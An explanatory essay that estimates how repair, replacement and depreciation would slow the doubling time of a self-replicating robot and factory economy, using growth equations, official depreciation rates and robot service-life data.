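# How much repair, replacement and wear slow the growth of a self-replicating robot economy

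## The claim, the objection and the quantities to be estimated

An industrial explosion is rapid, compounding growth of physical output, which could begin once automated factories can build more automated factories without human labour. Factories already make machines for other factories, but they cannot make the people who run them, so there is little point today in building machines much faster than the workforce grows. Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, starts from this limit in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026). Binder observes that people now consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and that most of what they reinvest only replaces worn-out capital.

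Robots that could do any manual job, with AI systems good enough to direct them, would remove the limit. Output could go into building more capacity, which would add to output, so the economy would grow like money at compound interest. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a research note by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, describes an array of machines, spread over many factories, that make parts for one another and can copy themselves only as a whole. The array includes buildings and infrastructure as well as robots, and these wear out at very different rates.

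### How fast the stock might double

Writers usually give the speed of growth as a doubling time, the number of years the stock of machines takes to double. The most recent doubling of the world's robots took six years, by Forethought's count. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that a self-replicating stock would take about a year to double at first, assuming today's physical technology and plentiful AI labour to run it. They compare what factories and robots produce in a year with what they cost. They call their note rough, and its appendix gives "1 year or less" in one place and "a few years" in another. Later doublings would come faster as experience made robots cheaper to build, until each took days or weeks.

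Other methods give similar estimates. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that a humanoid robot that costs about $100,000 and returns 200 per cent a year pays for itself in under six months, so a robot population funded by its own earnings could double within months. Binder uses US government tables of what each industry buys from the others, and finds that the automated economy would double roughly every year if it reinvested everything, or every 20 months if it reinvested half. People look to biology for the upper limit on growth rates. Duckweed can double its mass in less than 48 hours, fruit-fly populations double in days, and rat populations take about six weeks.

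These estimates measure different things. A payback time is based on what a robot earns and leaves out the robot's own wear. Neither of Davidson and Hadshar's calculations sets aside output to replace machines that wear out along the way. Binder does subtract depreciation, at the rates US government statisticians use, so although his estimate and Forethought's are both a year, only his accounts for wear. The animal figures also allow for losses, because a rat population has doubled only when twice as many rats are alive, however many died in the meantime, and each rat has been repairing itself throughout. Comparing a robot's payback time with a rat's doubling time therefore means comparing a figure before upkeep with one after it.

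Robot numbers can also double quickly without self-replication. *When will androids outnumber humans?* (Zaccone, Tunstall and Ausubel, 2026) fits a scenario in which humanoid robots go from about ten thousand in 2025 to a billion in 2050, doubling every year and a half, all built in conventional factories under human management. Forethought points to solar panels, smartphones and electric cars, each of which doubled about every two years when demand was high. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) uses precedents like these, along with factory building times and the supply of components, to estimate how many robots the world could make each year. In all such cases the rest of the economy supplies the factories and repairs, whereas a self-replicating stock of robots has to supply both from its own output.

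### The objection from wear

Robots that build robots wear down their own joints as they work, and the presses, furnaces and power stations they depend on age too, so some of each year's output has to go to repair and replacement. The strong form of the objection is that this share rises as the stock of machines grows, until little output is left for expansion.

It is hard to find an engineer or economist who has argued this objection to the industrial explosion at length under their own name. Alessio Zaccone, a physicist at the University of Milan, comes nearest with Jesse Ausubel, who directs a programme on the human environment at the Rockefeller University, and other colleagues, though they are not really objecting. In their model, installed robots produce new ones at one rate and retire at another, so the population sustains its own growth only where production exceeds retirement. They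 add that early generations may fail young until better design and maintenance stabilise their lifetimes. They have no measured value for either rate, and the scenarios they draw on record only the net stock of robots, not how many were built as replacements.

Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes the newsletter *Understanding AI*, presses the point harder. *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* is his debate with Ajeya Cotra, of the AI evaluation organisation METR, about when AI systems could keep themselves going if every human died. Lee imagines a robot that works for a week before a motor in its elbow wears out and it has to go back to the factory. He says no one could run a business that way, whereas a human body lasts for decades. That example is hypothetical and can't be used as data. His real example is Starship, a company whose delivery robots seemed to him ready to be everywhere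 six years earlier and still aren't. He suspects the reasons are reliability and the labour of maintenance, but admits he doesn't know exactly why. Cotra thinks robots lack good brains more than good bodies. Lee grants that if AI systems needed only a thousand bodies, they could tolerate weekly breakdowns and keep repairing or replacing them. So his objection is about how much repair and replacement millions of robots would need.

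Downtime lowers what a machine produces, which is a different loss from the cost of repairing it, though the same worn part often causes both. IEEE Spectrum's *Reality Is Ruining the Humanoid Robot Hype* reports robotics executive Melonie Wise's view that a factory running at 99 per cent reliability loses about five hours a month, and that a stopped production line can cost tens of thousands of dollars a minute. Many industrial customers therefore want 99.99 per cent, which would reduce the loss to about three minutes a month. According to Wise, the humanoid maker Agility has shown that level in some specific applications but not in general-purpose work.

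Otherwise the objection appears mostly in comment threads. Todd (2025), in *How quickly could robots scale up?*, gave order-of-magnitude estimates of how soon robots could become a major part of the workforce, and a reader replied that the estimates left out servicing. The reader calculated that a car driven twenty hours a day would cover about a million miles in three years and probably go through two engines and three transmissions. Todd had assumed a three-year life with little maintenance, and conceded that his hardware costs could be off by a factor of two. Neither had data on robots, so the exchange mainly shows how easily such an estimate can leave out maintenance.

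Published scepticism about explosive growth tends to rest on grounds other than wear and repair. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023) argues from diminishing returns, limits to scale and consumers running out of wants, not from wear. Readers who commented on the LessWrong posting of *The Industrial Explosion* raised raw materials and the time a solar panel needs to collect enough energy to make another panel. Optimists sometimes treat upkeep as negligible. RethinkX's *Disruptive Economics of Humanoid Robots* assumes that the running costs of humanoid robots will be very low from the start and fall quickly towards zero.

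### Gross and net replication

If a factory with ten machines builds ten more in a year, its gross replication rate is 100% per year. This rate is the new capacity the factory makes in a year divided by the capacity it already has, after accounting for materials and energy but before any upkeep. If two of the original machines wear out that year, two of the new ones replace them and the other eight add to the stock. The factory ends the year with eighteen machines instead of twenty, so its net replication rate, the rate at which the stock grows, is 80% per year.

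If the factory carries on in the same way, after ten years it has about 3,600 machines, against some 10,200 had nothing worn out. It still reaches 10,200, a little under two years late. Wear delays a slow-growing factory much more. If the ten machines could build only three a year and still lost two, one would be left for growth, and the stock would take more than seven years to double instead of under three. If they built two and lost two, the stock would not grow at all. The amount of wear is the same in all three cases, but its effect depends on the gross growth rate, so errors in estimating the gross rate and upkeep can make each other worse.

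The example also counts against the strong form of the objection, that replacement must take a rising share of output. The number of replacements grows, but they take two of every ten machines built in both the first year and the tenth, because building and wearing out both scale with the stock. The intuition behind the objection probably comes from ordinary fleets, where a factory of fixed size supplies a growing number of machines in use. A plant that makes ten robots a year, each lasting five years, can never support more than fifty, and at fifty every robot it makes is a replacement. A self-replicating stock avoids that ceiling as long as its output keeps pace with its size.

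The economy could still run into trouble if each machine began to wear faster, say because the factories ran through the night, or to build less, say because ore got harder to mine. The share of output that goes to upkeep also rises for a while as a young stock of machines ages. So the objection holds in a weaker and more useful form, which is that upkeep slows growth by some amount that has to be estimated. In a long discussion of *It's Time for a Self-Reproducing Machine*, a proposal for a small self-replicating factory, the proposer said that what the factory makes must at least be worth more than what it consumes.

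### What counts as upkeep

Upkeep is all the output used to preserve existing capacity, and a delivery van illustrates most kinds of it. When the van is beyond repair, the firm buys another, which is replacement. Before then, a garage inspects the brakes and changes the oil, which is maintenance. The oil is a consumable, which the van uses up within months. When the alternator fails, the mechanic fits a spare part that another factory had to make and a warehouse had to store. The firm may also scrap a van that still runs, because a newer model costs much less to fuel.

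Each has a counterpart in a robot factory. The factory replaces an arm with worn joints, or sends a technician or another robot to regrease the gearbox. It uses up drill bits, welding tips and furnace linings, and it needs elbow motors like the one in Lee's example. It may also discard a working welding robot because the latest one welds twice as fast. In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1*, the longer account of his calculation, Binder considers factories that run every hour of the week but still allows that cutting tools will wear out and that maintenance will sometimes stop the machines.

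Early scrapping makes replacement come sooner, as a breakdown in a machine's first year does, so it is part of replacement. It still needs to be distinguished from wear, because official depreciation rates combine the two. These rates measure the share of a capital stock's value that disappears each year. Binder notes that a large part of measured depreciation reflects obsolescence, the loss of value when something better comes along, and that machines would not become obsolete if technology were frozen. The official rate therefore overstates wear in a frozen-technology scenario, and it may well understate scrapping in a world where robots improve every few months.

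Maintenance and replacement also trade off against each other, since a firm that skimps on oil changes has to replace its vans sooner. Estimates of service life and maintenance cost therefore have to come from the same fleet. Combining the long life of a well-kept van with the small garage bill of a neglected one underestimates the cost of upkeep. Estimates for robots are open to the same mistake, because few people have run a general-purpose robot to the end of its life and recorded what it cost to maintain.

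To correct a claimed doubling time for upkeep, a reader needs to know whether it is gross or net. Davidson and Hadshar's one-year doubling time is gross, so it doesn't yet account for upkeep. Binder's is already net of depreciation, so deducting depreciation again would count it twice. The correction also depends on how long robots, machine tools and buildings last in continuous use, how much of a fast-growing stock is old enough to fail, how much maintenance, tooling and parts cost each year relative to the value of the equipment, and who does the repairs. With these values, a reader can convert a published gross figure into a net one and see how much the result changes if one of the values is wrong.

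## Writing the growth equation: from gross to net doubling time

Converting a gross figure into a net one takes a subtraction and a division. Suppose a stock of robots, machines and buildings runs without human workers and puts all its output into expanding itself. Each dollar's worth of the stock adds new capital at the gross replication rate, *a*. Over a year it also loses *d* dollars to depreciation and uses up *m* dollars on maintenance and consumables. The rest is the net replication rate, *g*:

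g = a − d − m

Each term is a share of the stock per year, so if *d* is 0.08, the stock loses eight per cent of its value each year, which lowers its annual growth rate by eight percentage points.

If these shares stay constant, the stock grows exponentially. After *t* years it is e^(gt) times its original size, so its doubling time is ln 2, about 0.693, divided by *g*. These are continuous rates, meaning that each new machine starts building as soon as it is finished. A stock that grows by 100 per cent in a year has a continuous rate of 0.693, and the ten-machine factory that grew by 80 per cent a year has a continuous rate of 0.59.

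This equation is a standard rule in economics with one term, *m*, added. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), a theoretical paper on growth, uses the usual form, in which capital changes each year by the saved part of output minus depreciation. That form has no *m* because economists normally measure output after subtracting what firms buy from one another, including repairs. Many models of an automated economy also leave out *d*. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, review theories in which capital can replace labour. In their account, an economy that runs on capital alone grows at the saving rate times the output per unit of capital. They ignore depreciation in most of the review for simplicity, so this is a gross rate from which upkeep must still be subtracted.

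The saving rate also matters. If people consume half of what the machines make, *a* halves but *d* and *m* stay the same. A stock that would otherwise double every year then takes two years to double with no upkeep, and 3.4 years if upkeep lowers its annual growth rate by 14 percentage points.

### Why the same upkeep can be trivial or fatal

The table applies an illustrative fourteen points, say eight of depreciation and six of maintenance, to stocks with different gross doubling times.

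| Gross doubling time | Gross rate *a* | Share of *a* that upkeep takes | Net doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.39 | 10% | 6.7 months |
| 1 year | 0.69 | 20% | 15 months |
| 2 years | 0.35 | 40% | 3.4 years |
| 3 years | 0.23 | 61% | 7.6 years |
| 5 years | 0.139 | 101% | never |

Upkeep multiplies the doubling time by 1/(1 − u/a), where *u* is *d* plus *m*. The larger u/a is, the more an error in *u* changes the doubling time. If upkeep is really 20 percentage points a year, a stock with a gross doubling time of one year takes 17 months to double instead of 15, and one with a gross doubling time of three years takes 22 years.

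The stock grows only if *a* exceeds *d* plus *m*. If upkeep is 14 percentage points a year, any stock with a gross doubling time longer than about five years shrinks.

In the model of Zaccone and colleagues, a population grows only if the ratio of production to retirement exceeds one, and this ratio can change with the size of the population. If robots become more productive as their numbers rise, a population that starts with a ratio below one can grow on its own once someone else has built it up to a critical size. If production gets harder as numbers rise, the population grows until the ratio falls to one and then stops. Neither outcome can happen with constant *a*, *d* and *m*, so the equation is best read as the growth rate at a given moment, and a forecast over several doublings has to include how these terms will change.

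### Machines that last a fixed number of years

Using a constant *d* assumes that the stock loses the same share each year whatever its age, as if a robot in its first week were as likely to fail as one in its tenth year. Some machines instead work at full capacity until they stop, like light bulbs. Boucekkine, Licandro and colleagues (2000), in *Vintage capital and the dynamics of the AK model*, work out how fast an economy grows if all its machines retire that way.

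Let each machine build *b* copies a year, after any maintenance, and work for exactly *L* years. Suppose production has been growing steadily at rate *g* for a long time. If nothing ever retired, the number of machines in existence would be this year's production divided by *g*. A fraction e^(−gL) of them would be more than *L* years old, and with fixed lives those machines are gone. The working stock is therefore production divided by *g*, times (1 − e^(−gL)). Since production is also *b* times the working stock, the two cancel down to:

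g = b(1 − e^(−gL))

The growth rate appears on both sides of the equation, so one has to find it by trial and error, which a spreadsheet does immediately. Steady growth requires *bL* to be greater than one, because a machine builds *bL* copies in its lifetime and has to do more than replace itself.

The next table uses *b* = 0.7, which would double the stock in almost exactly a year with no wear. The last two columns show the result if the stock instead loses a constant share of 1/*L* each year, so that machines last *L* years on average.

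| Life *L* | *g*, fixed life | Doubling time | *g*, constant share | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 0.70 | 1.0 years | 0.60 | 1.2 years |
| 5 years | 0.68 | 1.0 years | 0.50 | 1.4 years |
| 3 years | 0.58 | 1.2 years | 0.37 | 1.9 years |
| 2 years | 0.36 | 1.9 years | 0.20 | 3.5 years |
| 1.5 years | 0.07 | 10.6 years | 0.03 | 21 years |

A fixed ten-year life barely slows growth, because the stock grows about a thousandfold in ten years and few of the machines are old enough to retire. A fixed two-year life roughly halves the growth rate. If the average life is below about 17 months, growth stops whether robots last a fixed time or fail at random, because each machine builds fewer than one copy before it fails or is retired. For lives between 17 months and ten years, the choice of assumption matters a lot. With a five-year life, wear adds under two weeks to the doubling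 time if every robot lasts the full five years, and almost five months if robots fail at random. If a fault made many robots fail early, the result would be closer to the random case.

Boucekkine and colleagues' own example uses numbers closer to those of an ordinary economy. Machines last fifteen years, and saving would expand the stock by 8.3 per cent a year if no machines retired. With retirement, the stock grows by 3.0 per cent a year. Each machine makes only about 1.24 new machines in its life, so retirement reduces the gross rate by nearly two-thirds. If *b* were 0.7, the same fifteen-year life would have no visible effect on growth.

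The steady-state formula doesn't show that when the long-run growth rate changes suddenly in their model, actual growth doesn't move straight to the new rate. In their simulation, it jumps part of the way, climbs for fifteen years, then swings around the new rate as machines from successive periods retire. The swings occur because a burst of building leads to a burst of retirements one lifetime later. In a robot economy, those retirements would have little effect on growth if the stock had grown a hundredfold in the meantime, but the effect could be large if robots lasted two years and the stock doubled every two years. A count of robots taken just before the first big wave of retirements would then overstate growth.

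Dercuano, an online collection of notes, has a rule of thumb for the same relationship that compares the time a machine takes to copy itself with its mean time between failures. Growth is zero if the two are equal, and making machines more durable adds little once they run for a few copying times between failures. The note's suggested target is a copying time of 24 hours and a failure every eight copying times. If each failure destroyed the machine, failures would cut the gross growth rate by an eighth, and doubling the machine's life would recover only half of that loss. Engineers can repair most failures, though, so the time between failures is usually shorter than the service life, and the rule overstates the drag if it is applied to the time between breakdowns instead of the time until a machine is scrapped.

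### Correcting Davidson and Hadshar's factory calculation

We can now apply the equation to a published estimate. One of the two calculations in Forethought's note divides the capital of American factories by the value they add in a year. Using figures for 2022, Davidson and Hadshar get a doubling time of about two years, which adjustments then shorten to one year.

Their summary table gives the doubling time as value added divided by capital, but it should be capital divided by value added. The worked examples in their text use the correct ratio, so a billion-dollar factory that adds half a billion dollars of value a year needs two years to reproduce itself.

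They also print the figures as $2.6 billion of output from $5.4 billion of capital, but both should be in trillions. FRED's *Gross Domestic Product* series for manufacturing, which republishes US Bureau of Economic Analysis data, gives value added of $2.684 trillion in 2022. In an appendix to *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder puts all private plant and equipment in the United States at about $27 trillion, so $5.4 trillion would be a fifth of the total. The error doesn't change the ratio of output to capital, because it affects both numbers equally.

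Deciding which assets to count as capital is harder. Binder counts only equipment and structures, whereas *Net Stock of Private Fixed Assets by Industry*, an older official table, also includes software. If the $5.4 trillion includes assets that nobody has to build in a factory, the physical stock is smaller and the true gross rate is higher.

With the printed numbers the correction runs as follows:

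1. Value added of 2.6 divided by capital of 5.4 gives a gross rate *a* of 0.48 a year.
2. Dividing 5.4 by 2.6 gives a simple payback of 2.1 years. This is Davidson and Hadshar's two years, and it treats the new machines as idle until the whole stock has copied itself.
3. If each new machine starts work at once, the gross doubling time is 0.693 divided by 0.48, or 1.4 years.
4. Taking off an illustrative 8 per cent for depreciation, between the usual rates for buildings and for machinery, leaves 0.40 and a net doubling time of 1.7 years.

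The net doubling time is thus shorter than the original two-year estimate, because leaving out compounding lengthened that estimate by more than leaving out depreciation shortened it. Real factories would fall between the payback and compounding figures, since a half-finished plant produces nothing. Binder finds that a one-year delay in bringing buildings into use cuts his growth rate from 0.79 to 0.60, a bigger loss than the eight points from depreciation here.

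Davidson and Hadshar list several reasons why their figure might be too fast or too slow, but neither that list nor their footnotes mention depreciation. One footnote identifies the ratio as value added over property, plant and equipment, the term company accounts use for physical capital. The World Bank definition of value added, which Trading Economics reproduces on its *United States* page on manufacturing, makes no deduction for depreciation.

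They put labour at very roughly half of costs, and expect the gain from running factories day and night to outweigh it. Half is about right, since manufacturing pay in FRED's *Compensation of employees* series was $1.25 trillion in 2022, or 47 per cent of value added. If robots cost as much as the workers they replaced and the factories kept today's hours, the gross rate would fall to about 0.26. The stock would take 2.6 years to double before depreciation and about 3.7 years after it. This case is pessimistic, because the reason for using robots is that they should be cheaper. In it, eight points of depreciation add more than a year to the doubling time, compared with under four months in the earlier estimate.

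The order of the adjustments also matters. Davidson and Hadshar suggest that AI management could shorten the doubling time by a factor of two to four. Better management raises *a*, so the multiplier should be applied before wear is subtracted. Doubling a gross rate of 0.48 and then subtracting 0.08 gives a doubling time of about nine and a half months. Halving the net doubling time of 1.7 years gives a little over ten months, because it doubles the wear rate too, which is a separate assumption. If the extra output comes from longer hours, some of the wear will rise with it.

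Their other calculation divides the cost of a humanoid robot, about $100,000, by the $240,000 a year it might earn, which gives five months, and then lengthens this to allow for building new factories. It includes part of the wear on factories, because the price of a robot includes a share of the cost of the plant that made it, spread over the plant's life. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* also covers wear on the robot itself, by allowing $25,000 a year per $100,000 robot for electricity, computing, maintenance and depreciation. If the 200 per cent return is net of that charge, the charge lengthens the doubling time only from 3.7 months to 4.2, because it is small relative to the robot's earnings.

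### Counting maintenance only once

Value added already excludes some of what factories spend on maintenance, so subtracting all maintenance spending as well as depreciation would count that part twice. Plunkett Research's *Value Added to U.S. Economy by Manufacturing Sector* reproduces the Bureau of Economic Analysis definition of value added, which is an industry's sales less the goods and services it buys from others. When a factory pays a contractor to rebuild a press, or buys bearings and cutting tools, those purchases are therefore deducted before *a* is calculated. The wages of the factory's own mechanics are not deducted, because FRED's *Real Value Added by Industry* series defines value added as the sum of employees' pay, taxes less subsidies, and operating surplus.

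Suppose a factory with $100 million of capital sells $120 million of machines a year. It spends $60 million on steel, power and components, and $4 million on outside repairs and spare parts, which leaves value added of $56 million. Its own repair crew costs $3 million and depreciation is $8 million. For simplicity, its other jobs cost nothing. The factory then has 56 − 8 − 3 = $45 million for expansion, a net growth rate of 0.45 a year and a doubling time of 1.5 years. Maintenance costs $7 million in total, or 7 per cent of the value of the equipment. An analyst who subtracts all of it from value added counts the $4 million twice and gets a doubling time of 1.7 years. Subtracting the full $7 million would be right if the analyst started from the $60 million left after steel, power and components.

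The mistake adds two months to the calculated doubling time for this factory and much more for one with low value added. If value added were $20 million, the correct doubling time would be 7.7 years, but double-counting would give 14 years.

Human wages are a poor guide to the cost of in-house repair by robots. If an estimate treats all other labour as free, it is inconsistent to include full wages for mechanics. It should instead include the cost of the robots that do the work, whether they are assembling or repairing. If a firm records a major overhaul, such as an engine rebuild, as an investment, its cost shows up later as depreciation, and adding it to *m* would count it twice.

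*The AI Industrial Explosion* avoids most of these problems by splitting output according to its use. It counts purchased repairs and parts as inputs that industries buy from one another, and it enters replacement separately, with different depreciation rates for different kinds of asset. Binder then charges each industry for robots and computing in proportion to its current wage bill, which includes its mechanics' wages. At today's factory hours, his growth rate is 0.56 a year, which gives a doubling time of 15 months. Subtracting another 14 points would wrongly lengthen the doubling time to 20 months.

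Binder's figure leaves out the extra wear from running machines longer, because he assumes that a machine depreciates at the same annual rate however many hours it runs. He estimates that if depreciation rose in proportion to output, growth would be 2.5 percentage points lower in factories that run around the clock with normal stops for maintenance, and about nine points lower in factories that never stopped.

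## Choosing depreciation rates and service lives for robots and machinery

The growth equation requires a value for *d*, the share of the stock that depreciation removes each year. Statisticians infer this rate mostly from the prices of used machines and the ages at which firms get rid of them. Company accounts are a poor source because accountants often write machines off on schedules based on tax rules, long before anyone scraps them.

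### Resale prices and scrapping records

The American rates go back to studies for the US Treasury around 1980 by the economists Charles Hulten and Frank Wykoff. They collected prices of used machine tools, construction machinery, cars and office equipment, along with 8,066 records of buildings from a Treasury survey. Used prices alone make machines look too durable, because the machines that firms have already scrapped never come up for sale. Hulten and Wykoff therefore multiplied each price by the probability that a machine survives to that age. If ten-year-old lathes sell for half the price of a new one, but only 60 per cent of lathes last ten years, the average lathe has kept 30 per cent of its value. That is a loss of 11 per cent a year, compared with 7 per cent if the price is not corrected.

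They then fitted a flexible curve, which was close to geometric for most assets, meaning the asset loses the same share of its remaining value each year. The weak point is the survival odds, which came from an old Treasury bulletin on tax lives and from retirement curves that Robley Winfrey, an Iowa engineer, published in 1935.

The US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) still relies mainly on this work. It calculates an asset's annual depreciation rate by dividing a number called the declining-balance rate by the asset's service life. For metalworking machinery the declining-balance rate is 1.96, so a 25-year life gives 1.96/25, or 7.8 per cent a year. Leaving out the 1.96 gives a depreciation rate of only 4 per cent or, when converting 7.8 per cent back into a service life, 13 years instead of 25.

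Hulten and Wykoff had good resale data for assets that made up 55 per cent of American equipment spending in 1977. For much of the rest, including machinery specific to one industry, they used the average ratio from the assets they could measure. Most of the service lives come from Treasury studies of the 1970s to 1990s. Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion* describes the official rates as estimates from retirement ages, but BEA says it uses resale prices to determine how fast an asset loses value over its service life. The difference matters, since a used machine can work as well as ever and still lose value because it has fewer years left or a better model has come out.

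US government statisticians allow for this in their productivity statistics by assuming that a machine's output falls slowly at first. Under that assumption, a machine halfway through a 25-year life still does two-thirds of its original work, whereas the 7.8 per cent rate leaves only 36 per cent of its value. Part of the gap exists because the value curve covers a whole batch of machines, including those that firms have already scrapped.

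Statistics Canada runs a compulsory survey in which firms report the age, original cost and sale price of the assets they sell or discard. Baldwin, Liu and Tanguay (2015), in *An Update on Depreciation Rates for the Canadian Productivity Accounts*, estimated the fall in value and the pattern of scrapping together, and the Canadian work now covers about 52,000 records from 1985 to 2010. Statistics Canada also found that assets lasted about as long as firms had expected. That is reassuring, though firms tend to report round numbers such as 5, 10 and 20 years, and some may copy a life from their tax books.

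Since 2006, Japan has run a similar survey that asks each company for up to sixty randomly chosen disposals. Dutch statisticians tried the same approach in manufacturing and concluded that their survey had probably missed many discards, which would make machines look longer-lived than they are. Without such records, statisticians use the service lives in tax rules, which governments may set short to encourage investment, or insurance valuations, which give the cost of replacing a plant but not when it is replaced.

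### The official rates and why they disagree

The table lists American and Canadian depreciation rates side by side, with Canada's asset categories matched to the American ones. The American ranges show how much the rate for one kind of machine varies between industries.

| Asset | US rate per year | US service life | Canadian rate per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metalworking machinery | 7–16% | 12–27 years | 20% |
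| General industrial and handling equipment | 6–14% | 12–27 years | 18% |
| Machinery specific to one industry | 6–14% | 12–27 years | 20% |
| Steam engines and turbines | 5% | 32 years | 9% |
| Heavy trucks | 12–19% | 9–14 years | – |
| Cars | about 20% | up to 13 years | 30% |
| Mainframe computers, 1980–94 | about 30% | up to 16 years | – |
| Factory buildings | about 3% | about 30 years | 6–8% |

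Cars and computers have no single American depreciation rate. *Depreciation Schedules for Autos, Computers, and Computer Peripherals* lists the value they have left at each age, and the figures in the table are averages over the first five years. The computer data are decades old, so they are weak evidence about the servers that would run a robot economy.

Canada's depreciation rates for machinery are higher than the American rate in any industry, and Japan's are broadly similar to Canada's. Nobody has fully explained the gap between Canada and the United States. The American data are older, and the two countries may differ in how heavily firms use their machines, how machines are taxed and how easily firms can sell them second-hand.

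Estimates for buildings differ partly because of what each study counts. Sheharyar Bokhari and David Geltner applied Hulten and Wykoff's method to more than 100,000 sales of American commercial property between 2001 and 2014. They found that buildings other than apartments lose about 3.1 per cent of their value a year. But owners also keep spending on roofs, heating and refitting, which raises the sale price. For a 25-year-old building that spending came to another 3.5 per cent a year, so the total loss was 6.6 per cent, close to the Canadian figure. An analyst can use 6.6 per cent for *d*, or use 3.1 and put the other 3.5 into maintenance, but doing both would count that spending twice.

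The official lives also differ between industries for unclear reasons. BEA gives a metalworking machine a life of 14 years in the car industry and 25 years among machinery makers. If car plants run two shifts and machine shops one, both lives come to a little over 50,000 hours, which would suggest that machines wear out with use. But that is a guess, and car makers may simply replace machines when they change models. The figures for trucks don't fit the wear explanation. Haulage firms presumably drive their trucks more than other firms do, yet BEA gives those trucks a life of ten years, against nine elsewhere.

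### Why a higher rate can mean faster growth

Binder finds that construction and other capital have roughly equal weight in the fastest-growing economy. If half the stock is buildings that lose 3 per cent a year and half is machinery that loses 13 per cent, the average is 8 per cent, the illustrative rate applied earlier to Davidson and Hadshar's factory calculation. Rates in the Canadian range, 7 per cent for buildings and 19 per cent for machinery, give an average of 13 per cent.

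Raising the depreciation rate from 8% to 13% also changes the gross rate of 0.48, which already depends on a depreciation rate. Statisticians estimate the stock of machines in American factories by adding up past investment and writing it down each year, so a faster write-down leaves a smaller stock producing the same output, which raises the gross rate. Subtracting 13 points instead of 8 from an unchanged 0.48 would wrongly lengthen the doubling time from 1.7 years to 2.0.

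Pionnier, Zinni and Baret (2024), in the OECD paper *Measuring Capital and Multi-factor Productivity*, calculate that applying other G7 countries' depreciation assumptions to the United States would cut its net capital stock by up to a third. If the $5.4 trillion of manufacturing capital shrank by that much, to $3.6 trillion, the gross rate would be 0.72. Subtracting depreciation of 0.13 leaves 0.59, and the stock doubles in 1.2 years. So if the official American depreciation rates are too low, correcting them raises the growth rate in this calculation. The smaller stock and the higher depreciation rate are consistent, since the estimate of a stock that has been growing by 2 per cent a year falls by exactly a third when its depreciation rate goes from 8 to 13 per cent and past investment stays the same.

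This offset applies only when statisticians have misjudged today's stock. If future robots wear out faster than today's machines because they work harder, the extra wear reduces growth by its full amount.

Combining fixed service lives with official net capital stocks makes growth look too fast. Imagine a plant that buys one robot a year and scraps each after twelve years of full output. Its twelve working robots have on average about half their lives left, so they might sell for about half of what they cost new. Output divided by their resale value is then about twice output divided by their cost new. Anyone who assumes that machines keep their full capacity until they retire has to use the cost new, but official net stocks are much closer to the resale value.

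### Industrial robots

Official American depreciation tables have no separate line for robots. The nearest match is probably machinery in the car industry, which has a 14-year service life and loses 12 to 14 per cent of its value a year.

The International Federation of Robotics, the industry's trade association, assumes by convention that a robot works for twelve years and then leaves the stock all at once. A pilot survey of robot companies in 2000 suggested that the true average was nearer fifteen years. The federation mostly calculates the number of robots in use from past sales and the twelve-year rule, so that number can't be evidence that robots last twelve years. Growth rates calculated from the federation's stock figures also depend on this rule.

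Many economists prefer a constant depreciation rate. Georg Graetz and Guy Michaels, in their study of robots and productivity, use 10 per cent a year. At that rate, half of a batch is gone after about six and a half years and 28 per cent is left after twelve, when the International Federation of Robotics assumes that all the robots have been retired. Neither assumption matches how factories retire robots, because some fail early and others pass to a second owner after a model change.

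The choice matters little for a fast-growing stock, since with lives this long it changes a one-year doubling time by only about two months. The number of hours robots work each year matters more.

### Humanoid robots

No humanoid robot has done commercial work for long enough to show whether it could last ten years. The most specific record needs some caution because it comes from a manufacturer. Figure, a Californian company, reported in November 2025 that its robots had run for about 1,250 hours over eleven months at a BMW plant in South Carolina, equivalent to 52 days of continuous running. It said the forearm was the part that failed most. Figure retired the robots when its next model arrived, so their wear-out age is unknown. The record also has no failure rate that anyone outside the company has checked.

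Forecasters have had to assume a service life for robots. Todd's estimate used three years. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* allows a quarter of a robot's price each year for replacement and running costs combined. Spending the whole allowance on replacement would imply a four-year life, so the implied life is longer than that.

Component ratings alone don't give a robot's service life either. Engineers usually rate a bearing by the running time that nine out of ten will survive. If a humanoid had thirty joints, each with one bearing rated at 20,000 hours, and the bearings failed independently, only about 4 per cent of robots would run that long without a bearing failing. A mechanic can replace a joint, so the robot's service life may be much longer than the rating.

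Uncertainty about how long robots last matters more when robots are expensive. With a $30,000 body, Binder's fastest-growing economy spends 1.4 per cent of its output on making robots, compared with 17 per cent on machinery and nearly 20 per cent on construction. If that economy grows at 0.79 a year and its robots last two years on average instead of five, it has to make about 30 per cent more robots, which would still take under 2 per cent of output. If the body costs $300,000, the same error in robot life has about ten times the effect on the share of output. When robots are cheap, it is therefore more important to get the lives of presses and buildings right than those of robots.

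### Wear from age and wear from use

Binder distinguishes structures and pipelines, which mostly weather, from equipment with moving parts, such as gearboxes, which wears roughly in proportion to output. A factory roof corrodes at about the same rate whether or not the machines beneath it are running. Official depreciation rates don't separate weathering from wear through use.

A robot that lasts twelve years on two shifts, or about 4,000 hours a year, works about 48,000 hours in its life. If all its wear comes from use, running it continuously for 8,760 hours a year shortens its life to five and a half years. If half its wear on two shifts comes from age, running it continuously raises its annual loss by a factor of 0.5 + 0.5 × 8,760/4,000, or about 1.6, and it lasts seven and a half years. The table gives lifetimes for other working patterns, calculated the same way.

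| Hours behind the twelve-year life | Life at 8,760 hours, all wear from use | Life at 8,760 hours, half from use |
|---|---|---|
| One shift, 2,000 a year | 2.7 years | 4.5 years |
| Two shifts, 4,000 a year | 5.5 years | 7.5 years |
| Three weekday shifts, 6,000 a year | 8.2 years | 9.8 years |

The number of shifts on which a service life is based therefore matters as much as the service life itself, but published figures often omit it. The federation's twelve-year figure, for example, is an average over plants with very different operating hours.

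Wear depends on load, speed and the number of starts and stops, as well as hours of use. The life of a ball bearing falls with the cube of its load, so a robot arm that carries 20 per cent more than its bearings' rated load wears them out in 42 per cent fewer hours. Working the arm faster also wears out the bearings in fewer hours, because they turn more each hour. Starting and stopping wears some equipment more than running does. Furnace linings, for example, crack as they cool and reheat, so continuous operation could lengthen their lives.

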